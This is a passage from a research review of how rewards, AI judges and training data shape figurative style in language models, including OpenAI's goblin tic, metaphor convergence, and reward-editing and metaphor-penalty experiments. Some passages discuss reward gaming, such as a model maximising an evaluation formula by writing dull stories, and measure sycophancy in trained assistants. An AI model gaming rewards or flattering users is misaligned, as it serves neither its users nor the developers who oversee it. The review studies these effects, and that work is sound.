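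The failure would be easy to miss in practice, because only the scrambled copies exposed it. On pairs of real stories, the same judges gave varied and sometimes sensible answers when the criterion was "more creative". For example, Zephyr's imitation-trained version preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its prompt and stopped mid-sentence. Developers who include creativity among a judge's criteria, as the MT-Bench prompt does, could run the same check without human ratings, because it is already clear which text is the real story.

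Even the judges that passed the check were little better than chance, at 50 to 70%, at noticing that a story had been written for a different prompt. This is a serious weakness when judging an assistant's responses, because a judge could reward a whimsical paragraph for its charm without marking it down for ignoring the user's question.

### An AI judge and human reviewers

Of two public benchmarks of AI writing, EQ-Bench uses an AI judge to score creative writing, while Hemingway-bench, from the company Surge AI, uses human reviewers. These reviewers objected to metaphors piled on top of one another. Surge sells human ratings to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people notice faults that AI judges miss.

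The reviewers object more to the number of metaphors than to their presence, and a simple reward can get this wrong. If a judge's choices lead a reward model to add 0.20 per metaphor, an answer with one metaphor scores 0.20 more than a plain answer, and an answer with three scores 0.60 more. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the one-metaphor answer relative to the plain one by about 7, and the odds of the three-metaphor answer by about 400. Readers who enjoy one metaphor but find three tiresome would then get the version they like least.

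A direct test would give human reviewers and an AI judge versions of the same answers with zero, one and three metaphors. If the reviewers' preference peaked at one metaphor and the judge's kept rising, the judge would be over-rewarding figurative language in the way the reviewers complained about. Comparing the two benchmarks' rankings can't show this, because models that stack metaphors also differ from other models in many other ways.

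## Figurative habits in deployed models

A deployed assistant is trained with imitation, several rewards and written instructions, so it is usually hard to trace a writing habit to any one of them. Outsiders can count how often a model uses a figure of speech, but only the developer can check which answers earned higher rewards. OpenAI checked this for ChatGPT's overuse of goblins and gremlins in metaphors.

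### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff weren't especially alarmed by the increases. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the words may still have been rare.

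The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found creature words concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rates:

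- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

A playful system prompt alone could produce much of this difference. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

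These answers weren't counterfactual pairs. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so it may have earned a higher reward for its playfulness rather than for the goblin. OpenAI could separate the two effects by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and scoring it again.

OpenAI concludes that it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures, but it doesn't say how much higher. The difference could have been small. Under the amplification formula in the first section, a rare word becomes 2.75 times as common when the reward bonus divided by β is about 1.01. If β is 0.1, the bonus is about 0.10, which corresponds to raters choosing the goblin version 52.5% of the time. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's β and reward scale are unknown.

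The case is weaker evidence about what raters prefer. OpenAI designed the reward to encourage a playful personality, so it was supposed to score playful answers above plain ones. Raters comparing ordinary answers might not prefer those that mention goblins. OpenAI also doesn't say whether people or models made the judgments behind the reward.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. Staff tracked creature words during training and found that as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

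If the rates of goblin mentions with and without Nerdy rise by the same proportion, a Nerdy response is still far more likely to mention a goblin. But ChatGPT gave 39 times as many responses without Nerdy as with it, so even a low rate without Nerdy produced many mentions.

The amplification formula predicts this equal rise for a rare word if the same reward applies in both conditions. The model seems to have learned to write about creatures more often in general, although the reward was meant to teach it how to be Nerdy. A developer therefore can't assume that rewarding whimsy in one setting will affect only that setting.

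OpenAI describes a second route, through the reuse of the model's own writing:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. Training makes the model write more answers of this kind.
3. The developer collects some of the model's answers as examples for later training.
4. A later model imitates the examples, goblins included.

The last step doesn't need the original reward, so a habit can persist after the developer has removed its cause. Reuse can also compound a small preference. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and whoever selects the examples picks such answers 1.5 times as readily as others. The examples then contain about 1.5 goblin answers per 1,000. If each new model matches its examples and the selection repeats, the rate reaches about 7.6 per 1,000 after five rounds. (These numbers are invented.)

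When OpenAI searched the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, it found many with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. This fits the explanation that reused answers passed on the habit, but OpenAI doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples. The reward may also have affected GPT-5.5, because the model's training began before staff found the cause.

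### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested that model in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction against them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which rules out six named creatures and all others "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

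Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when the Nerdy personality was no longer available, but this doesn't show that the model had lost the habit. If the people who had used Nerdy began receiving ordinary responses, ChatGPT's total mentions of goblins would have fallen by about 66% with no change to the model.

Banning particular words can also shift a habit to other words. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied names such as Elara and Elias, which recur in AI-written stories. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two randomly chosen characters had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. Banning a list of names made those names rarer, but the models then overused new ones, and the share of names used by real people fell by more than half. The Codex instruction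 covers every kind of creature, which should prevent a simple switch from goblins to badgers, but it still allows a switch to enchanted objects.

### Counting figures of speech

Researchers outside AI companies can't inspect the rewards used to train deployed models, so they compare AI writing with human writing. For *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) asked six models for one-sentence literary texts on love, longing, friendship, hope and despair. Two people then labelled the similes, metaphors, exaggerations and contrasts in 100 texts from each model and 100 by Persian speakers. GPT-4.1 used the most figures of speech overall and included a simile in all 100 of its texts.

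Asking for a literary text invites figures of speech, so this result doesn't show how GPT-4.1 writes when someone asks about a laptop. The human texts aren't a neutral comparison either, because the researchers prioritized texts that contained at least one figure of speech.

The AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored GPT-4.1 relatively low for originality, even though GPT-4.1 used figures of speech and one of the three originality questions asked whether the sentence contained one. Its imagery was also repetitive. In GPT-4.1's texts about hope, "night" appeared 15 times and "heart" 11 times, while no word except "hope" appeared more than five times in the human texts on that theme. Raters who like figures of speech but prefer familiar ones would push a model towards this kind of writing, but GPT-4.1 could also have learned it from Persian texts before any rater was involved.

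The researchers had planned to use AI judges to label the figures of speech, but Claude and GPT-4o often confused similes with metaphors. Anyone who uses a model to count figures of speech in a large set of answers would need people to check a sample.

In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted a construction that many people now associate with AI, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical name for this kind of self-correction, which often replaces a term with a stronger one. It is a figure of speech, but both halves can be literal. Boggia compared human texts with texts by three sizes of Claude, using prompts that didn't mention the figure. The table gives its frequency per 10,000 words.

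| Genre | Human | Claude | Claude / human | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

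Claude used the figure more than people did in speeches and less than they did in informal answers, the genre closest to a chat assistant's usual work. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for tests on seven genres. The human speeches date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so some of the difference in speeches could reflect changes in fashion.

The counting program's errors add another uncertainty. When Boggia checked an Italian version against human labels, 82% of the passages it flagged in AI text were genuine examples, but only 17% were in human text, where most of the flagged passages were ordinary uses of words like "but". If the English program makes errors at the same rates, Claude used the figure of speech about 11 times as often as people did in speeches, and about three quarters as often in informal answers. The overuse in speeches is therefore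 better supported than the underuse in answers.

Boggia suspects that raters reward the figure of speech because it sounds confident, and that models also learned it from promotional writing on the web. Boggia acknowledges that this is an inference, since the study didn't compare base models with trained ones.

Stock phrases are easier to count than figures of speech. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared about eight million words and punctuation marks of AI text with the same amount of human text. Distinct four-word sequences made up 69% of the total in the AI text and 89% in the human text. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the AI text and 870 times in the human text. However, the AI text came from several models given a set of prompts, and answers to similar prompts will share phrases whatever raters prefer.

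Massaro also compared a 2022 memoir by ChatGPT with *The Education of Henry Adams*. The passage he quotes from Adams develops a metaphor of life as a card game, while the ChatGPT passage has almost no imagery and relies on phrases such as "spent countless hours". Two hand-picked passages prove little, but they illustrate that early users of ChatGPT had more reason to call its writing bland than whimsical.

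### Metaphors about time

When a prompt asks for a metaphor, the only thing left open is which one the model uses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They plotted the answers by similarity of meaning, and two groups stood out. The larger group compared time to a river, and the smaller compared it to a weaver.

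Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. They found one dominant image and many rarer ones:

| Image | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

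The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers contained several metaphors. Of the 617 that contained just one, 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled answers from 43 other models that Jiang's team had tested. The river appeared in 90.2% of those answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried 11 other topics, including love, travel and the internet. Time was among the least varied, so it shows more convergence than most of the others.

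Jiang and colleagues tested a wider range of requests, scoring how similar a model's answers to the same prompt were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average score exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and format. Pairs of answers from the original data still exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

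Neither team has comparable data from human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and they might choose it nearly as often as the models do. The models could therefore use the river because raters favour typical text, or merely because they learned that it is the most common metaphor. Giving a base model and its trained version the same request would help separate these explanations.

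The wording of the request also affects how often models use the most common idea. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective ones reduced that idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. However, the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and many more answers were impossible to classify.

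### Lighthouse keepers named Elias

A habit that is rare in human writing is easier to trace to post-training. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from different developers write 20,000 stories in response to bare requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half contained a lighthouse. The researchers then looked for the 11 words in published novels and in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. The table shows how often each word appears per million words.

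| Word | AI stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its pretraining data would almost never write about Elias. The names are more common in the post-training data, but still far rarer than in the models' stories. About 4% of the stories in the post-training data contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples for imitation, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning.

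This pattern makes preference training a plausible cause, but Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the chosen answer of each preference pair. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, the labels would not have trained the model to favor them. Counting these words in both answers would test this.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation. Many of the other stories in the post-training data involved copyrighted characters or sexual content, which developers may train models to avoid. Stories about lighthouse keepers could then become common because they are safe, even if no rater particularly likes them. Some stock metaphors might be common for the same reason.

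Researchers could trace metaphors the way they have traced names and settings. Work on individual words has been less conclusive. Boggia describes a study by Juzek and Ward of the overuse of "delve" and "intricate", which found no evidence that the models' architecture or raw training data explained it. Their comparisons of models were consistent with a role for human feedback but didn't establish one. Boggia also cites research by Reinhart and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models differed from human style more than base models did. Instruction tuning can include imitation as well as preference training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of raters.

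### Changes between versions

Mentions of goblins became more common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, but other measurements suggest that writing style doesn't change steadily in one direction. In the *Feedback Forensics* comparison, labels for creativity rose across Claude models but fell and then recovered in ChatGPT. The share of time metaphors that used a river was about ten percentage points lower in the newer models Schaeffer tested than in the 43 others. The newer models came from different companies and the prompt wording differed slightly, so the drop may not reflect a trend.

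*'The Fourth Truth Of Pain' Graveyard*, a writer's online collection of drafts, includes attempts by models from 2022 to 2025 to continue a poem by William Empson. The early GPT-3 samples are dark, odd and often incoherent. Those from later GPT-3 models and the first ChatGPT are mostly rhymed and sentimental, with frequent appeals to hope and love. The writer blames reinforcement learning from human feedback for the change and thinks models began to recover in late 2024, mainly because of reasoning and developers' efforts to fix the problem.

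The samples support the rival view that preference training can make writing more conventional. They are weaker evidence about the recovery, because the writer's method also changed. By 2025, the writer was asking the model for ten possible directions, a critique of each and at least two rounds of revision. An older model might also have written better with these instructions, if it could follow them.

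### What OpenAI says about style

A developer's stated intentions help to distinguish an accident of training from a deliberate choice. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest model spec* summarises two sections on style from an earlier version. One described a warm, empathetic and helpful default manner, which the model could adapt, and the other covered formatting and delivery, with "clarity and usability" as the goal. The *Model Spec* (2025), published shortly before GPT-5.1, also aimed for models that are useful and meet the needs of users and developers.

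By these standards, a metaphor belongs in an explanation if it makes the explanation clearer or the user wants it. The goblins in Nerdy responses were at least close to what OpenAI had requested, since it had prompted the model to use playful language. That reason doesn't justify the goblins that appeared without the prompt.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance. It is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

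In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had removed or shortened passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. He objects to treating these passages as matters of style. With fewer specific rules, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a new verbal habit departs from what OpenAI intended.

Two parts of the new version could still apply to figurative language. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is a risk when rewards come from raters' first impressions. According to Newsroom America, a new subsection explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. An assistant that followed it might notice that a user had already seen several dragon metaphors that week and explain the laptop fan plainly.

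## What happens when the reward or the training data is changed

When OpenAI removed the reward for creature metaphors, it also retired the Nerdy personality, so the later fall in goblin mentions doesn't show how much the reward had mattered. A better test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the reward, and compare the results. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this for wordiness and flattery. Other researchers have penalised ornate prose, built rewards from professional edits and trained models on novelists' books. None of these experiments changed figurative language alone, but they test how far a model's style depends on its training.

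### One model, two rewards

A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Liu and colleagues changed only these final weights. To reduce a preference for length, they estimated a direction C, the pattern of numbers that tends to accompany longer answers. They then removed some of that pattern from the list of weights, w:

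new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

w·C is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, so it measures how strongly the weights reward the pattern. If λ is 0, the score doesn't change. At 1, the score no longer tends to rise with the model's internal measure of length, and above 1 it tends to fall as that measure rises. For each trait, the researchers chose the λ that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two percentage points. They prepared edits for length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, but not for figurative language.

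They then trained two small assistants, one with the original reward and one with an edited reward that combined several of these corrections. Both runs used the same starting model, prompts, training schedule and penalty for drifting. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers to 100 new prompts.

| Assistant | Training reward | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None yet | 53% | 6% | 4.24 |
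| | Original | 74% | 8% | 4.29 |
| | Edited | 58% | 4% | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None yet | 66% | 6% | 3.85 |
| | Original | 70% | 11% | 4.02 |
| | Edited | 55% | 3% | 4.01 |

Qwen's share of wordy answers rose by 21 points with the original reward but only 5 with the edited one, which is good evidence that the reward caused most of the increase. The gap between the two runs is roughly 2.4 standard errors, but each reward was tested in only one run, so some of the gap could be due to chance in training.

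Llama was different, because two thirds of its answers were already too wordy before this training began. The original reward raised that share only slightly, and the edited reward brought it below its starting level. A reward can therefore reduce a habit that it didn't create. If a penalty made an assistant use fewer metaphors, that alone wouldn't prove an earlier reward had taught it to use them.

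### A penalty for piled-up metaphors

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, studied something closer to figurative language. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, to write long stories, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring each story on six strengths, such as a distinctive voice and vivid scenes, and on a list of faults. The researchers added overwrought language to the faults after noticing that models trained towards the strengths wrote purple prose. They give no figures for this, but their observation suggests that rewarding vivid writing can produce ornate writing as a side effect.

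The new rule lets the judge deduct up to 20 points for strained metaphors, for sentences that sound literary but mean nothing, and for too many figures of speech close together, "EVEN IF individual figures are well-constructed". It also suggests considering whether a reader would tire of the comparisons and want to skim past them.

The penalty enters the reward in two steps. The story's score is

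score = strengths − faults + bonus − extra penalty

where the strengths add up to at most 100 points and the ten faults to at most 151. The researchers divide this by 108, the highest possible score, and then adjust it for repetition and length. A story that improves from 15 points of overwrought language to 5 therefore gains about 0.09 before those adjustments.

The second step compares five stories that the model has written for the same prompt:

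advantage = (story's reward − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five

Training makes stories with a positive advantage (a score above their group's average) more likely. If all five stories in a group lose the same 15 points for overwrought language, the average also falls by 15 points and the deduction cancels out. The penalty therefore works only when some stories are plainer than others. The researchers also added a human-written story to each group, with a reduced weight, which could provide a contrast when the model's own stories are all ornate.

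The paper doesn't report a run without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is hard to isolate. The table compares the model before and after training, with GPT-5.4's stories for reference. GPT-5.4 was also the judge here, using a separate set of categories in which 20 is the worst score.

| Fault | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple prose | 15.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
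| Forced poetry or metaphor | 17.4 | 16.3 | 8.4 |
| Weak dialogue | 11.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative | 8.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Amateurish writing | 11.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

Training roughly halved the last three faults but reduced purple prose and forced metaphor by only about 6%. Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that ornate prose may depend more on the habits of the model they started with. The method could also be partly responsible, because the original stories scored so badly for forced metaphor that there may have been few plain ones in a group to reward, and the same rubric gave points for rich sensory detail. The penalty's effect may still have been larger than the measured fall, since without it the prose might have become even more ornate, as it did in the earlier attempts.

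Two people with experience in copyediting or freelance writing then rated stories and other texts without knowing which model wrote them. The trained model beat the original in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, although both raters found some of its language heavy. The raters often disagreed about individual pieces. One gave a mock-Arthurian quest about washing dishes 5 out of 5, while the other gave it 2 and complained that the metaphors often didn't match the action.

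### Rewards built from professional edits

An AI judge may have the same preference that a developer wants to correct. In one example from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), a language model chose its own passage over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, praising the imagery in its own and criticising Ernaux's description as literal.

The researchers trained reward models on professional edits instead. Each of their 1,282 pairs contained an AI-written paragraph and a version in which a trained writer had corrected faults such as cliché and purple prose. They labelled the edited version as better and used 1,000 pairs for training, showing each in both orders. Some of the reward models also learned to predict a quality score from 1 to 10 for each paragraph.

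Edits have an advantage over ordinary preference pairs, in which a rater may have to choose between two bad answers. An edit shows what an expert would have written instead, and both versions follow the same instructions. But an editor might cut a simile, fix a sentence and remove an explanation in the same paragraph, so the two versions aren't a counterfactual pair, which would differ in only one feature.

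A reward model could also learn to recognise human wording rather than good writing, because people had written or edited every preferred paragraph, while every rejected one was unedited model output. The final test is important because it used only AI-written text. A language model produced several revisions of a draft, and the reward model ranked them. Nine experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point.

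This is well above chance, but the reward model only selected among finished revisions. An assistant trained against the same reward for thousands of steps might learn to score well with writing that experts dislike. The agreement rates also measure overall writing quality. Editors had deleted some similes and replaced others with fresher images, and a reward for figurative language needs to make the same distinction, but the rates don't show whether this reward model learned it.

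### Fine-tuning on authors' books

Developers can also change the examples a model imitates without changing the reward. In the comparison of literary excerpts described earlier, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt over one by a trained writer, calculated from the reported odds ratios.

| Readers and question | AI with prompting only | AI after fine-tuning |
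|---|---|---|
| Experts: better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: better writing | 57% | 70% |
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report a similar reversal in a study with the same design and 131 lay judges. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only a prompt, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning. Lay judges preferred the AI in both conditions. They usually cited how easily the text flowed, while experts discussed imagery, sentence structure and how a narrator's voice served the passage.

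A little extra training greatly changed the experts' verdict on ChatGPT's writing. The median cost of training the model and generating the text was $81 per author, and results were no better for authors with more text to learn from. This suggests that the model already had most of the necessary skill and that its earlier training had led it to write differently. But the books did teach it something about each author, so the experiment can't fully separate new skill from skill the model already had.

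The reversal also doesn't show that raters caused the original style, because fine-tuning could override habits learned from imitation as well as habits learned from preference training. To tell these apart, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model saved before and after preference training, and compare how much each copy's style changes.

Clichés account for part of the experts' dislike of the prompted excerpts. An AI detector flagged 97% of these excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts tended to reject those the detector scored as most clearly artificial. Measurable features of style, mainly cliché density, explained 16.4% of that link, so most of it came from something else. After fine-tuning, they explained 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model that imitates a richly figurative novelist may use fewer clichés but more metaphors.

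The increase in general readers' preference for AI writing after fine-tuning is relevant to the claim that ordinary raters keep assistants tied to a familiar style. The Bradley-Terry model can turn these results into an estimate of how a direct comparison would go:

odds of choosing fine-tuned over prompted = (0.70 / 0.30) / (0.57 / 0.43) ≈ 1.8

General readers would choose the fine-tuned excerpt an estimated 64% of the time, and experts 79%. These figures are rough because the prompted excerpts covered 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30, but they suggest that lay raters might reward less clichéd writing if they saw it. In ordinary preference training, raters can choose only between answers the model already writes, and both may contain the same stock phrases.

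### Suppressing figures of speech without losing the useful ones

The main objection to penalising figures of speech is that it could make fiction flat and remove analogies that help people understand. An unintended effect of the scoring in *POLARIS* shows how fiction could become flat. As a comparison, Rajendhran and colleagues trained the same small model to imitate human stories directly. The resulting stories averaged more than twice the requested length and had little plot or coherence. They were also very plain, scoring 1.4 out of 20 for forced metaphor.

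The benchmark EQ-Bench Longform normally converts that score r into credit as follows, while every other category can earn at most 20 points:

credit = 5 × 20 × ((20 − r) / 20)^1.7

The failed model earned about 88 points, roughly two thirds of its total, for avoiding forced metaphors, while the successfully trained model earned about 6. Their overall scores were 41.9 and 45.7 out of 100, while the original model scored only 32.2, although its stories were far more coherent. When all categories were weighted equally, the failed model's score fell to 26.0, the original's rose to 42.6 and the successful model's rose to 59.8. The first formula was used for evaluation, not as a training reward, but a model trained to maximise it could gain a great deal by writing dull stories.

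Fiction can still be good when its prose is plain. GPT-5.4's stories had less than half as much purple prose as the trained Qwen model's, and scored higher for character, plot and emotion. GPT-5.4 judged its own stories, so the results may be biased in its favor, but the gap in purple prose is large.

A penalty that increases with each additional metaphor would do less damage than a fixed penalty per metaphor. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a reward model adds 0.20 for each metaphor in an answer. A developer could subtract either 0.30 per metaphor or 0.10 times the square of the number of metaphors. The table shows how much training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of each answer relative to a plain one.

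| Metaphors in the answer | No penalty | Flat penalty | Growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 3 | 403 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both penalties make the answer with three metaphors about 20 times less likely relative to the plain one, but only the flat penalty also discourages a single metaphor. The rule in *POLARIS* resembles the growing penalty because it targets density. Neither penalty measures whether a remaining metaphor helps the reader.

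Whether a metaphor is a fault depends on what the user asked for. When Claude Sonnet 5 evaluated the assistants for Liu and colleagues, it counted wordiness or flattery as a fault only if it was "PRESENT AND UNWARRANTED by the user's request". The same test would suit metaphor, which might be a fault in a biopsy report but not in a bedtime story. But only the evaluator applied this test. The edited reward used the same weights for every request in a dataset.

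A reward model may need different weights for figures of speech in different tasks. In the invented example from the controlled tests, people chose the figurative version in 35% of explanations and 75% of fiction. A reward that matched these preferences would subtract 0.62 for figures of speech in explanations and add 1.10 in fiction. Developers could sort requests by task and edit the reward separately for each. This may not take much data, because Liu and colleagues found that 100 pairs of answers per category usually led to the same choice of main correction as the full set.

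Overcorrection would be easy to miss. One of their benchmarks contains 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the other. The edits raised the reward models' average accuracy on these pairs from 32.8% to 50.8%. Any edit that favours short answers would raise this score, even one that goes too far, because the benchmark leaves out pairs where people preferred the longer answer. A test set made only of answers with bad metaphors would miss overcorrection in the same way. The two-point limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but a small category such as fiction could be harmed without exceeding that limit.

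A penalty might also replace one habit with another. In the length-penalty experiment described earlier, a model's answers became shorter but more confident. Liu and colleagues' evaluator also checked for unsupported confidence, but their results tables omit it, so the same thing could have happened there unnoticed. *POLARIS* offers a possible example in fiction. Training cut the penalty for stock phrases from 4.3 points out of 15 to 0.4, but the human raters found the new stories crowded with jargon and overly specific detail. One story about a hacker's first date described the conversation in terms of firewalls and packet loss. The rater who liked it more thought the jargon mostly worked but was overused.
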